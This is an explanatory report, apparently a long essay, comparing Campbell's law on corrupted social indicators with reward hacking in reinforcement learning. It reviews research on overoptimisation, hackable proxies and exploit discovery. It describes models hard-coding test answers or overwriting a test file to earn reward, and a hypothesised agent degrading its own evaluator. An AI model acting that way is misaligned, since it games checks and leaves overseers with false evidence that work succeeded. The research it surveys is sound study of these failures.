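# Features of reinforcement learning that change predictions drawn from Campbell's law

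## What does Campbell's law predict, and which features of reinforcement learning could change it?

Campbell's law is a claim in social science about what happens to a statistic once people in authority use it to make decisions. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who wrote widely on how governments should evaluate their programmes, proposed it in the 1970s with police forces, schools, factories and armies in mind. Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models, works similarly. Each attempt at a task receives a numerical score, which determines how the model changes. How well Campbell's prediction applies to reinforcement learning depends on how much of it rests on features of human institutions that a training run does not share.

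### Two claims in one sentence

Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In this report, an indicator is a number someone uses to judge how well a person, organisation or model is doing. Gaming means raising the indicator without achieving what its designers meant it to measure.

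Campbell himself spoke of two laws, one about corruption of the figure and the other about corruption of the work it measures. Either kind of corruption can occur without the other. A clerk who backdates a form corrupts the figure but leaves the work unchanged. A Soviet nail factory with a target in tons may report its tonnage truthfully and still make nails too large for most uses. Both kinds occurred in one of Campbell's police examples, in which some American departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers left citizens' complaints unrecorded, which inflated the rate. They also struck bargains in which a burglar got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed.

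The law is also a claim about degree ("the more ... the more"), which Campbell illustrated by comparing Chicago's elections with its census. People trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the elections had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. He thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", but later researchers quantified the effect.

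### Corrupted scores, distorted care

Schools are a good place to measure corruption of an indicator because researchers can give pupils a second test with no stakes. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) defines test-score inflation as the extent to which scores on the high-stakes test rise faster than scores on the no-stakes test.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, made such a comparison in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another in 1987. It published scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 was the national median for the spring of third grade and each tenth was a month of schooling. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986, 3.7 on the new test in 1987, and 4.3 on the new test by 1990. The researchers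 then gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored about 3.8, roughly four months below the 1986 median. When the researchers converted this score to norms about as recent as the new test's, it was 3.7, six months below the 4.3 that the district reported.

To check whether children had tried less hard because the test did not count, the researchers gave another sample of pupils a parallel form of the new test, also without consequences, a few weeks after the official one. The results agreed to within a month of schooling or two percentile points, so low effort cannot explain much of the gap. The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had fallen in reading too, but scores on the new one had barely risen since its first year, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both.

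These were preliminary findings from one grade in one district, and a critic writing in *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that nobody outside the project can identify the district or the tests. The objection matters less now because later comparisons name their states. They use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with low stakes for schools. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Some of the Texan improvement was real, since the state's NAEP gains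 in fourth-grade mathematics were larger than the nation's.

The broadest estimate is much smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that, from 2009 to 2024, trends in state test scores exceeded NAEP trends by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The paper adds that some of this gap may come from differences in what the tests cover rather than from inflation. Inflation looks common, but usually smaller than in the notorious cases.

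The English health service is a better example of distortion of the process itself. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each hospital trust and similar body an annual star rating, a single score that summed up some 50 targets, and managers with poor scores were more likely to be sacked. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes what followed. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 hospitals in England reported virtually nobody waiting over twelve months for a planned admission. The shares waiting that long in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

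Part of this was corruption of the figures, as in the schools. Officially, 96 per cent of emergency patients in 2004/05 got through within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported that they had. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

Other hospitals met their targets by changing the care they gave. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed the ambulances' next calls. Some cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The hospital didn't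 need to falsify any figures, because new patients did get their appointments sooner, at the expense of follow-up patients.

Bevan and Hood do not conclude that the improvement was fake. Auditors found signs that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied, but nobody checked the data systematically, so it is unknown how much of the gain was genuine. Campbell's law is compatible with this because it predicts a pressure and its direction, but not its size.

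### What the law takes for granted

Campbell did not list the conditions under which his law holds, but his cases and later ones share several. These conditions are so ordinary in human institutions that there was little reason to mention them.

Scoring is rare. The school district tested each spring and the health service published its stars once a year, so anyone trying to game the scores had few chances and waited months to learn whether a trick had worked. Each attempt also has lasting consequences. The eye patients who lost their sight did not regain it when the next year's round began. Good results can also raise later targets. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so, as Bevan and Hood recall, a prudent factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

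Bevan and Hood treat gaming as a product of motive and opportunity. They sort health-care providers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who do not hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the government's goals but will cheat the targets given reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who do not share the goals at all. Not every case is clearly deliberate. Some of the improper changes to waiting lists came from junior staff who were following an established but incorrect procedure, and a teacher who drills likely exam questions may sincerely regard it as good teaching. Still, most of this gaming is deliberate, and a person might decide against it out of conscience or fear of discovery.

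The authorities cannot observe what such people are thinking. A ministry that sees a target met cannot tell from the figure whether things are going well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, or whether somebody has falsified the data. The files do not settle the question either. Police could drop complaints because no independent record of them existed, and at five of the nine trusts with improper waiting lists, the adjustments came to light only after outsiders pressed. Statistical analysis of answer sheets has exposed some cheating teachers, but it too relies on traces the cheating left. These gaps in information suit the people in charge. Campbell had already observed in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control.

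Last, nobody can replay the same years without the reform to see what would have changed. Bevan and Hood could not observe England after 2001 without star ratings, so they compared it with its neighbours instead. The closest Campbell could find to such a test was the New Jersey trial of a guaranteed income, which he admired enormously. It followed about 1,200 families for three years and cost about $8 million, and a quarter of the comparison group had dropped out by the end.

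### Reinforcement learning on one coding task

Suppose a company trains a language model to program better by giving it thousands of practice tasks. In one task, the company prompts the model to repair a faulty function in a small software project. The function should return the median of any list of numbers. The project includes a file of three tests, each of which runs the function on one particular list and compares the result with the right answer.

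The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, given the prompt and everything written so far. The computer picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Explanations, lines of code and commands to open files are all produced this way. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network. A large model has many billions of them.

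A *rollout* is one attempt, from the prompt to the scored result. Because each fragment is a random draw, eight rollouts from the same prompt will usually differ. One may repair the function, another may introduce a new bug, and a third may run out of time. When a rollout ends, a program runs the three tests and returns the *reward*, which is 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails. In other set-ups, the reward comes from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an AI judge.

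The *update* turns rewards into changes of the weights. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the training program compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another. It computes for each an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure has about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights slightly to make the choices in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less probable. In this simple form, every choice in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the calculation doesn't single out the line of code that fixed the bug.

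Before another rollout of the task, the system performs an *environment reset*, which discards the altered project and loads a fresh copy with the original fault. Files deleted in one rollout are therefore restored for the next. The reset does not change the weights, so whatever the update reinforced persists. Engineers also periodically save a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, which they can later reload, compare with other checkpoints, or use to resume training under a different reward.

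Suppose one rollout leaves the fault alone and adds three lines of code that return the right answers for the three lists in the test file. Another overwrites the test file so that every test passes. Both earn a reward of 1, though neither has produced a function that finds medians. This is *reward hacking*, in which the model earns high reward without doing the intended task. The flaw that makes it possible (too few tests, or a test file the model can edit) is a *loophole*, and the particular behaviour that takes advantage of it is an *exploit*.

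Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, put the problem in terms of two quantities. The *true reward*, r*, is what the designers want, and the *proxy reward*, r̃, is the score that training optimises. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

Δ = r* − r̃

If the true reward is 1 for a working function and 0 for a useless one, an honest repair has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, while the three hard-coded answers have a gap of 0 − 1 = −1. The update uses only r̃, so if the two successes in the group of eight are one honest repair and one set of hard-coded answers, both get the same +1.7. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. They trace it to Goodhart's law, which came from an economist and is closely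 related to Campbell's law. They also warn against trusting unit tests just because they are automated, since a check on the final result does not cover how the model reached it.

Both of Campbell's claims have counterparts here. One of his own examples was the teaching contractors in Texarkana, who were paid according to pupils' test gains and taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Hard-coding three medians is much the same, while overwriting the test file is closer to falsifying a waiting list. After either exploit, a passing score no longer shows that the function works. The process is affected too, because the reward in reinforcement learning drives the learning as well as monitoring it, so each rewarded exploit changes the policy as well as the score.

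The analogy holds so far, but the coding task lacks most of the features that the schools and hospitals shared. The differences fall into five categories.

| Feature of reinforcement learning | Counterpart in institutions | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Very many trials | Schools and hospitals get about one round of scores a year, and tricks spread slowly. | Does a learner with vastly more attempts find loopholes that people miss, and how does a rare exploit become a habit? |
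| Environment resets | Harm lasts: patients stay blind, and this year's result can set next year's target. | What happens to gaming when a failed or destructive attempt costs the learner nothing afterwards? |
| Readable weights, along with full logs of rollouts | Motives are private and records patchy; much gaming surfaces by accident or through outsiders. | Can developers find gaming in the logs or inside the network, and can they still find it once they train against the detector? |
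| Pressure without intent | People mostly decide to game, and conscience or fear holds some of them back. | Which safeguards still work when an update reinforces an exploit whether or not anything intended it? |
| Repeatable training | A government can amend or drop a target but cannot run the same years again. | Do rollback and retraining remove gaming, or does it return in another form? |

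## Does more optimisation always mean more gaming?

Campbell claimed that the more an indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, but nobody could test this by varying how much Chicago's vote count or census was used. Researchers can run this kind of test in reinforcement learning. They can stop training earlier or later, use a larger model, and score the same policy on both the proxy reward and a better measure that isn't used in training.

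Reinforcement learning experiments support a weaker claim than Campbell's. As training goes on, the proxy reward tends to rise faster than the true reward. But the true reward usually rises too at first, and in many experiments it never falls.

### Which proxies can go wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe however hard one optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

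J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a household robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the second result. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

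That changes if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, which gives it a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its proxy reward is 0.9, but its true reward is 1.9. The first robot scores higher on the proxy even though it does less for its owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all policies, including those that choose actions at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't change this. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but training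 adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so its possible policies don't form such a list.

The theorem concerns what is possible, not how much training it would take to reach the worse policy, how likely that is, or how large the loss would be. The definition also treats harmless disagreements like dangerous ones. A robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on a dishwashing proxy, which makes the proxy hackable, but no robot is likely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Almost any proxy could therefore mislead at some amount of optimisation, but only experiments can show how much.

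### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used language models from the GPT-3 family to measure how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised more against a proxy. Thousands of human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They also used this model to label the better response in pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against these smaller models, which served as the proxies.

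They measured the dose by how far training had moved the policy from its starting point, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each response y that the trained policy produces, divide its probability under the trained policy, π(y), by its probability under the starting policy, π₀(y). Take the natural logarithm, and average over the trained policy's responses:

KL = average of ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

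An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If the starting policy chose evenly between two answers and the trained policy always gives one of them, KL is ln 2, about 0.7. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in a thousand, KL is about 6.9. Gao and colleagues use the square root, d = √KL. In their runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

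For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

where the starting policy counts as zero, α sets the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are round numbers for illustration:

| Distance d | KL | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 900 | 4.5 |
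| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 55 | about 3,000 | about 0 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Here that is 3, so the peak is at d = e³, or about 20. The gain is back to zero when ln d = α/β = 4, at a d of about 55. Whatever the constants, a run that reaches about 2.7 times the peak distance ends up no better than the policy it started from. Meanwhile, the proxy reward keeps rising roughly linearly with d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would miss the decline.

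Gao and colleagues think two different failures produce this shape, one of which is noise. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent random error, and the true reward and the error follow bell curves with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and lucky errors, so each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, only half a point of true reward. More selection inflates the proxy score further but never makes the true reward fall. The Texan test scores look like this, since they were inflated but partly real.

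The researchers attribute the fall mostly to how the proxy behaves on unfamiliar text. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. On this reading, β measures how badly the proxy misjudges unfamiliar text. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew larger. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

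Updating the proxy during optimisation should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers trained a new reward model after each of k equal stages, the final true reward would be βd ln k higher than in one continuous run. In the example above, four stages of five units would each add 3 to the true reward, for a total of 12, compared with 5 for a continuous run of 20 units. They did not run this experiment, and the calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the formula holds over short distances.

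KL is an imperfect measure of how much optimisation has been applied. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to produce the same improvement, or the same damage, as *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n responses without further training and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore little guide to a safe limit for another. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. It worked much like stopping earlier, with no measurable improvement in the true reward at a given KL distance.

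The researchers warned in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curve might not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences stood in for the true reward, the same formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

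Gao and colleagues had not managed to determine how the peak depends on the data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used each proxy to pick among up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly as √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain in true reward were strictly proportional to √ln M, increasing the data 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, would raise that gain by only about 40 per cent.

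A theoretical explanation is that the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only as √ln n, and M comparisons give information about only a limited number of candidates. The gain from optimisation therefore cannot grow faster than √min(ln M, K), where K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation has no more information to use, and the risk of overoptimisation grows. If this is right, the amount of optimisation that a proxy can support rises very slowly as developers spend more on measurement.

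The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57 per cent. Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so their work does not replace the 2022 curve.

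### Why the true reward turns down

The curve describes the fall but doesn't derive it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for small environments in which every state and action can be listed. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. All the possible points together form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, with some angle between them.

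A simplified clinic has the same geometry. Suppose it spends half its capacity on follow-up appointments and leaves the other half idle. Its indicator counts only new patients, though an hour of follow-ups is worth two hours of new appointments. If a clinic filled with follow-ups has a true value of 1, this one starts at 0.5. As managers push up the number of new patients, they first fill the idle hours, and the true value rises to 0.75. Once the clinic is full, more new patients means fewer follow-ups, and by the time the last follow-up has gone, the true value is back to 0.5, even though the indicator has risen throughout. The English eye hospital that cancelled follow-ups had, in effect, reached this capacity limit.

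In the general account, training starts inside the polytope and moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face, still gaining proxy reward but more slowly. The true reward may fall in this new direction, and the same can happen each time the policy reaches another face and turns again.

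Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. Designers must first name the largest angle θ that they believe could separate the proxy from the true reward. They then watch how much proxy reward each unit of movement through the polytope earns, and stop when it falls below

sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector)

In the clinic, the vector has length 1 and the angle is 63 degrees, so the threshold is 0.89. While there are idle hours, each unit of movement earns 1. Once new patients displace follow-ups, each unit earns 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the process just as the clinic fills up. If new patients were instead worth twice as much as follow-ups, the angle would be 27 degrees and the threshold 0.45. The process would then continue past that point, which would be correct because the true value would still be rising.

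The researchers tested both the explanation and the rule on grids, cliffs, trees and random environments with at most a few hundred states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. In the rest, the strongest optimisation did no harm. That proportion can't be applied to real systems, because it depends on the researchers' method of generating proxies, which was to blend the true reward with a random one.

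Stopping by the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it halts as soon as any candidate true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If designers underestimate θ, they lose the guarantee. For a language model, they would also have to estimate how often the policy takes every action in every state, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results even in much smaller systems.

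### Sudden shifts in more capable learners

More optimisation can also mean using a stronger learner, and the evidence on whether this increases gaming is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. To their surprise, the larger policy overoptimised no more than the smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy.

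In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of widely differing sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly when the larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour.

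The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where the true reward was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed it slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, so traffic flowed freely on the main road, which had many more vehicles. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes. A developer who saw only the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this.

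The abrupt falls make it dangerous to extrapolate from small models, but some of these cases are debatable. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a threat. In Riverraid, when the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks flew better and also earned more true reward.

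The results may disagree because Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch in each simulator, while Gao and colleagues started from trained language models and used a learned proxy. In the motorway simulator, a single manoeuvre separated the intended behaviour from the exploit, so gaming would jump once a network could find that manoeuvre. Because Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of policy, they could have missed such a jump.

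### Gaming an evaluator and degrading it

All these experiments hold the proxy fixed. A sufficiently capable learner might also make itself harder to judge. Wang and Huang (2026) try to include that possibility in an economic model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' real goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

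Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, the evaluation covers one of them with the correct weight, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With one unit of effort to divide, an even split gives the best true value, 1.41. At λ = 0.5 the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the covered dimension, and the true value is 1.34. At λ = 0.9 it puts in 99 per cent, and the true value falls to 1.09. This is close to Campbell's claim, since the loss grows as behaviour depends more on the measure. But doubling the agent's effort budget, which is how the model represents capability, raises the true value by 41 per cent at any given λ.

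Wang and Huang prove that the agent always neglects the uncovered dimensions to some degree and so falls short of the best possible result. They do not prove that the result is worse than it would have been without optimisation, or that the shortfall is large.

Wang and Huang's next result concerns agents that use tools. Each new tool can interact with every existing one, so the number of aspects of quality that need checking grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. This follows from their assumptions. They also conclude that gaming gets worse without limit, but that requires distortion to grow steadily as coverage falls, which their earlier proof does not establish.

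One of their replies to critics is also weak. They argue that a single overall score can cover only one dimension of quality. But the true value in their own model is a single weighted sum, so an evaluator that reported that sum accurately would cause no distortion.

Wang and Huang call everything so far the *Goodhart regime*, in which the agent games the evaluation but leaves it intact. In what they call the *Campbell regime*, the agent also puts part of its effort into making the evaluation less effective, by producing work that is harder to assess. Campbell's own law covered both. Overwriting a test file, as in the coding task, doesn't fit either definition neatly, because Wang and Huang have in mind outputs that confuse an evaluator and exclude changes to its code.

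One conjecture is that, above some threshold of capability, an agent gains more by degrading the evaluation than by doing the work. Just above that threshold there may be a "capability trap", in which a more capable agent produces worse results for its designers. A better evaluator might not solve the problem, because the agent could degrade it faster than the designers could improve it.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that this part of the model is unproved. It assumes that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents become more capable, and the argument for a threshold depends on a mathematical condition that they have not verified in general. They report no experiments. In practice, the distinction would affect how designers use the overoptimisation curve. They can hope to measure how much optimisation is safe for a fixed evaluator, but that measurement would go out of date if the policy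 could change how well the evaluator works.

### Two learners and a barometer

The method of learning can matter as much as the amount. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small problem in which a dog in Scotland wants a walk. The dog earns 8 points for going out in sunshine without a coat and 4 for going out in rain with one. It loses 8 points if it gets the coat wrong, and 1 point for each turn it spends indoors. Air pressure usually determines the coming weather. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer, which is usually right. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high", with no effect on the weather.

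Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each. A2C found the best strategy every time, which was to wait for the barometer to read high and then go out without a coat. DQN learned every time to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. DQN averaged 2.05 points and A2C averaged 4.15, although DQN was trained for five times as many episodes. When Ashton let the algorithms see the pressure directly, DQN stopped pressing the button.

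Ashton's explanation is that DQN learns *off-policy*, from past experience gathered under many earlier strategies. That experience doesn't record whether the dog had pressed the button just before a reading, so sunny walks after genuine high readings also raise the value DQN assigns to faked ones. A2C learns *on-policy*, from the results of what it is currently doing, so if it starts pressing the button, it soon gets wet and learns from that. Ashton offers this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately. Two algorithms with default settings on one toy problem are also weak evidence about off-policy or on-policy algorithms in general.

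The dog's error also differs from the others in this section because its reward was the true one. The dog mistook a sign of good weather for a cause, much as a government might try to raise a statistic that accompanies prosperity but does not cause it. On-policy learning could correct this error because the real weather determined the points. It does not offer the same protection when the reward itself is flawed. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which is also on-policy, and their policies still overoptimised.

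## How do repeated trials and resets turn a rare exploit into a habit?

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it in some rollout. Gaming therefore develops in two stages. In the first, discovery, a rollout contains the exploit and earns proxy reward for it. In the second, amplification, successive updates make the exploit more probable until the policy uses it most of the time. A training run makes so many attempts that it can discover exploits no school or hospital would find. Amplification is less certain because a single successful rollout barely changes the policy.

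### Finding an exploit once

Suppose each rollout has the same small probability p of containing the exploit, whatever happened in the others. The chance that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each attempt, a school that makes one attempt a year for thirty years has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A training run with 300 steps of 256 rollouts makes 76,800 attempts and has about a 54 per cent chance.

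The comparison is a little unfair, because a country has many schools. Ten thousand schools would make 300,000 attempts in thirty years, which gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them finds the trick. But the other schools would still have to hear about it. In a training run, all the rollouts come from the same weights, so an update that reinforces an exploit in one rollout affects every later rollout. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that more rollouts per prompt can also bring forward the *onset* of gaming, the training step at which an exploit becomes common.

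Even a large number of rollouts can miss a very rare exploit. By the same formula, a run needs about 0.7/p rollouts for an even chance of at least one occurrence of the exploit, and about 3/p for a 95 per cent chance. If the exploit has a probability of one in a billion per rollout, 76,800 rollouts have less than a 0.01 per cent chance of containing it.

### What resets add

A teacher who tries to alter answer sheets and fails may lose her job, and she can't try again on the same sheets. In the coding task from the first section, a rollout that wrecks the project gets a reward of 0, the same as one that leaves the bug in place, and the reset undoes the damage. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, their advantages are zero, so the update doesn't make the failed attempts less probable.

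Some systems can also reset to a point partway through a task, which makes exploits much easier to find. Suppose an exploit in a video game requires the player to reach a certain room, which happens in one attempt in 1,000, and then to make an odd move, which happens in one visit in 100. An attempt from the start of the game has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the exploit. An agent that can save the game in that room and reload it will need about 100 tries from there.

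*Go-Explore* (2019) searched the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by returning to saved states and exploring onwards from them. The search found a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", that makes gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring sequence of moves used the bug. The researchers had to filter those sequences out before training a policy on the rest. A later version of the work, *First return, then explore* (2020), trained a policy on the same game, with no penalty for losing a life. The policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster.

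Searches still turn up new loopholes in this game after decades of study. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug that lets an agent collect the same key repeatedly and earn unlimited points.

An agent can find an exploit without being able to repeat it reliably. An exploit that depends on exact circumstances is easier to repeat when every reset restores them. In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg trained networks to play the game Q\*bert with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the weights and builds on the versions that score best. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), one bug they found raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. But *Back to Basics* (2018) reports that when the team tested the network from varied starting conditions, 22 of 30 runs scored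 low.

Game companies now search for exploits on purpose. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an agent to score against the goalkeeper, giving the agent a human player's controls and limiting its reaction speed. They rewarded it for goals, with smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots. Each run took 16 to 152 minutes on one PC.

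Twenty ordinary runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, produced only two strategies. Nine runs settled on a snapshot from the left and eleven on a backhand from the right. The researchers then trained agents one after another and withheld the reward for any goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's, from within two metres of the same spot. Six of the resulting strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

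So the additional trials made the agent better at a few exploits without making it try many different ones. Removing the reward for known exploits widened the search, but with diminishing returns. In a series of thirty agents, the first ten all found a usable strategy, while only three of the last eleven did. Two series with different seeds also found slightly different sets of strategies. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that an exploit's absence after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. Loopholes also don't have to be programming errors. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models rediscovered loopholes in institutional rules during training.

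### How fast an exploit could grow

Once the policy has some probability of using an exploit, the form of the update determines how quickly that probability grows. Suppose the policy has two behaviours, an exploit and an honest attempt, with probabilities p_e and p_h and average proxy rewards r_e and r_h. Each behaviour has a number called a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number.

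The *natural policy gradient* is a version of the update that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. With logits adjusted directly, it raises each logit at a rate proportional to that behaviour's reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to multiplying each probability by the exponential of the behaviour's value and rescaling so that they sum to 1. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows in a straight line:

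ln(p_e ÷ p_h) after t steps = ln(p_e ÷ p_h) at the start + η(r_e − r_h)t

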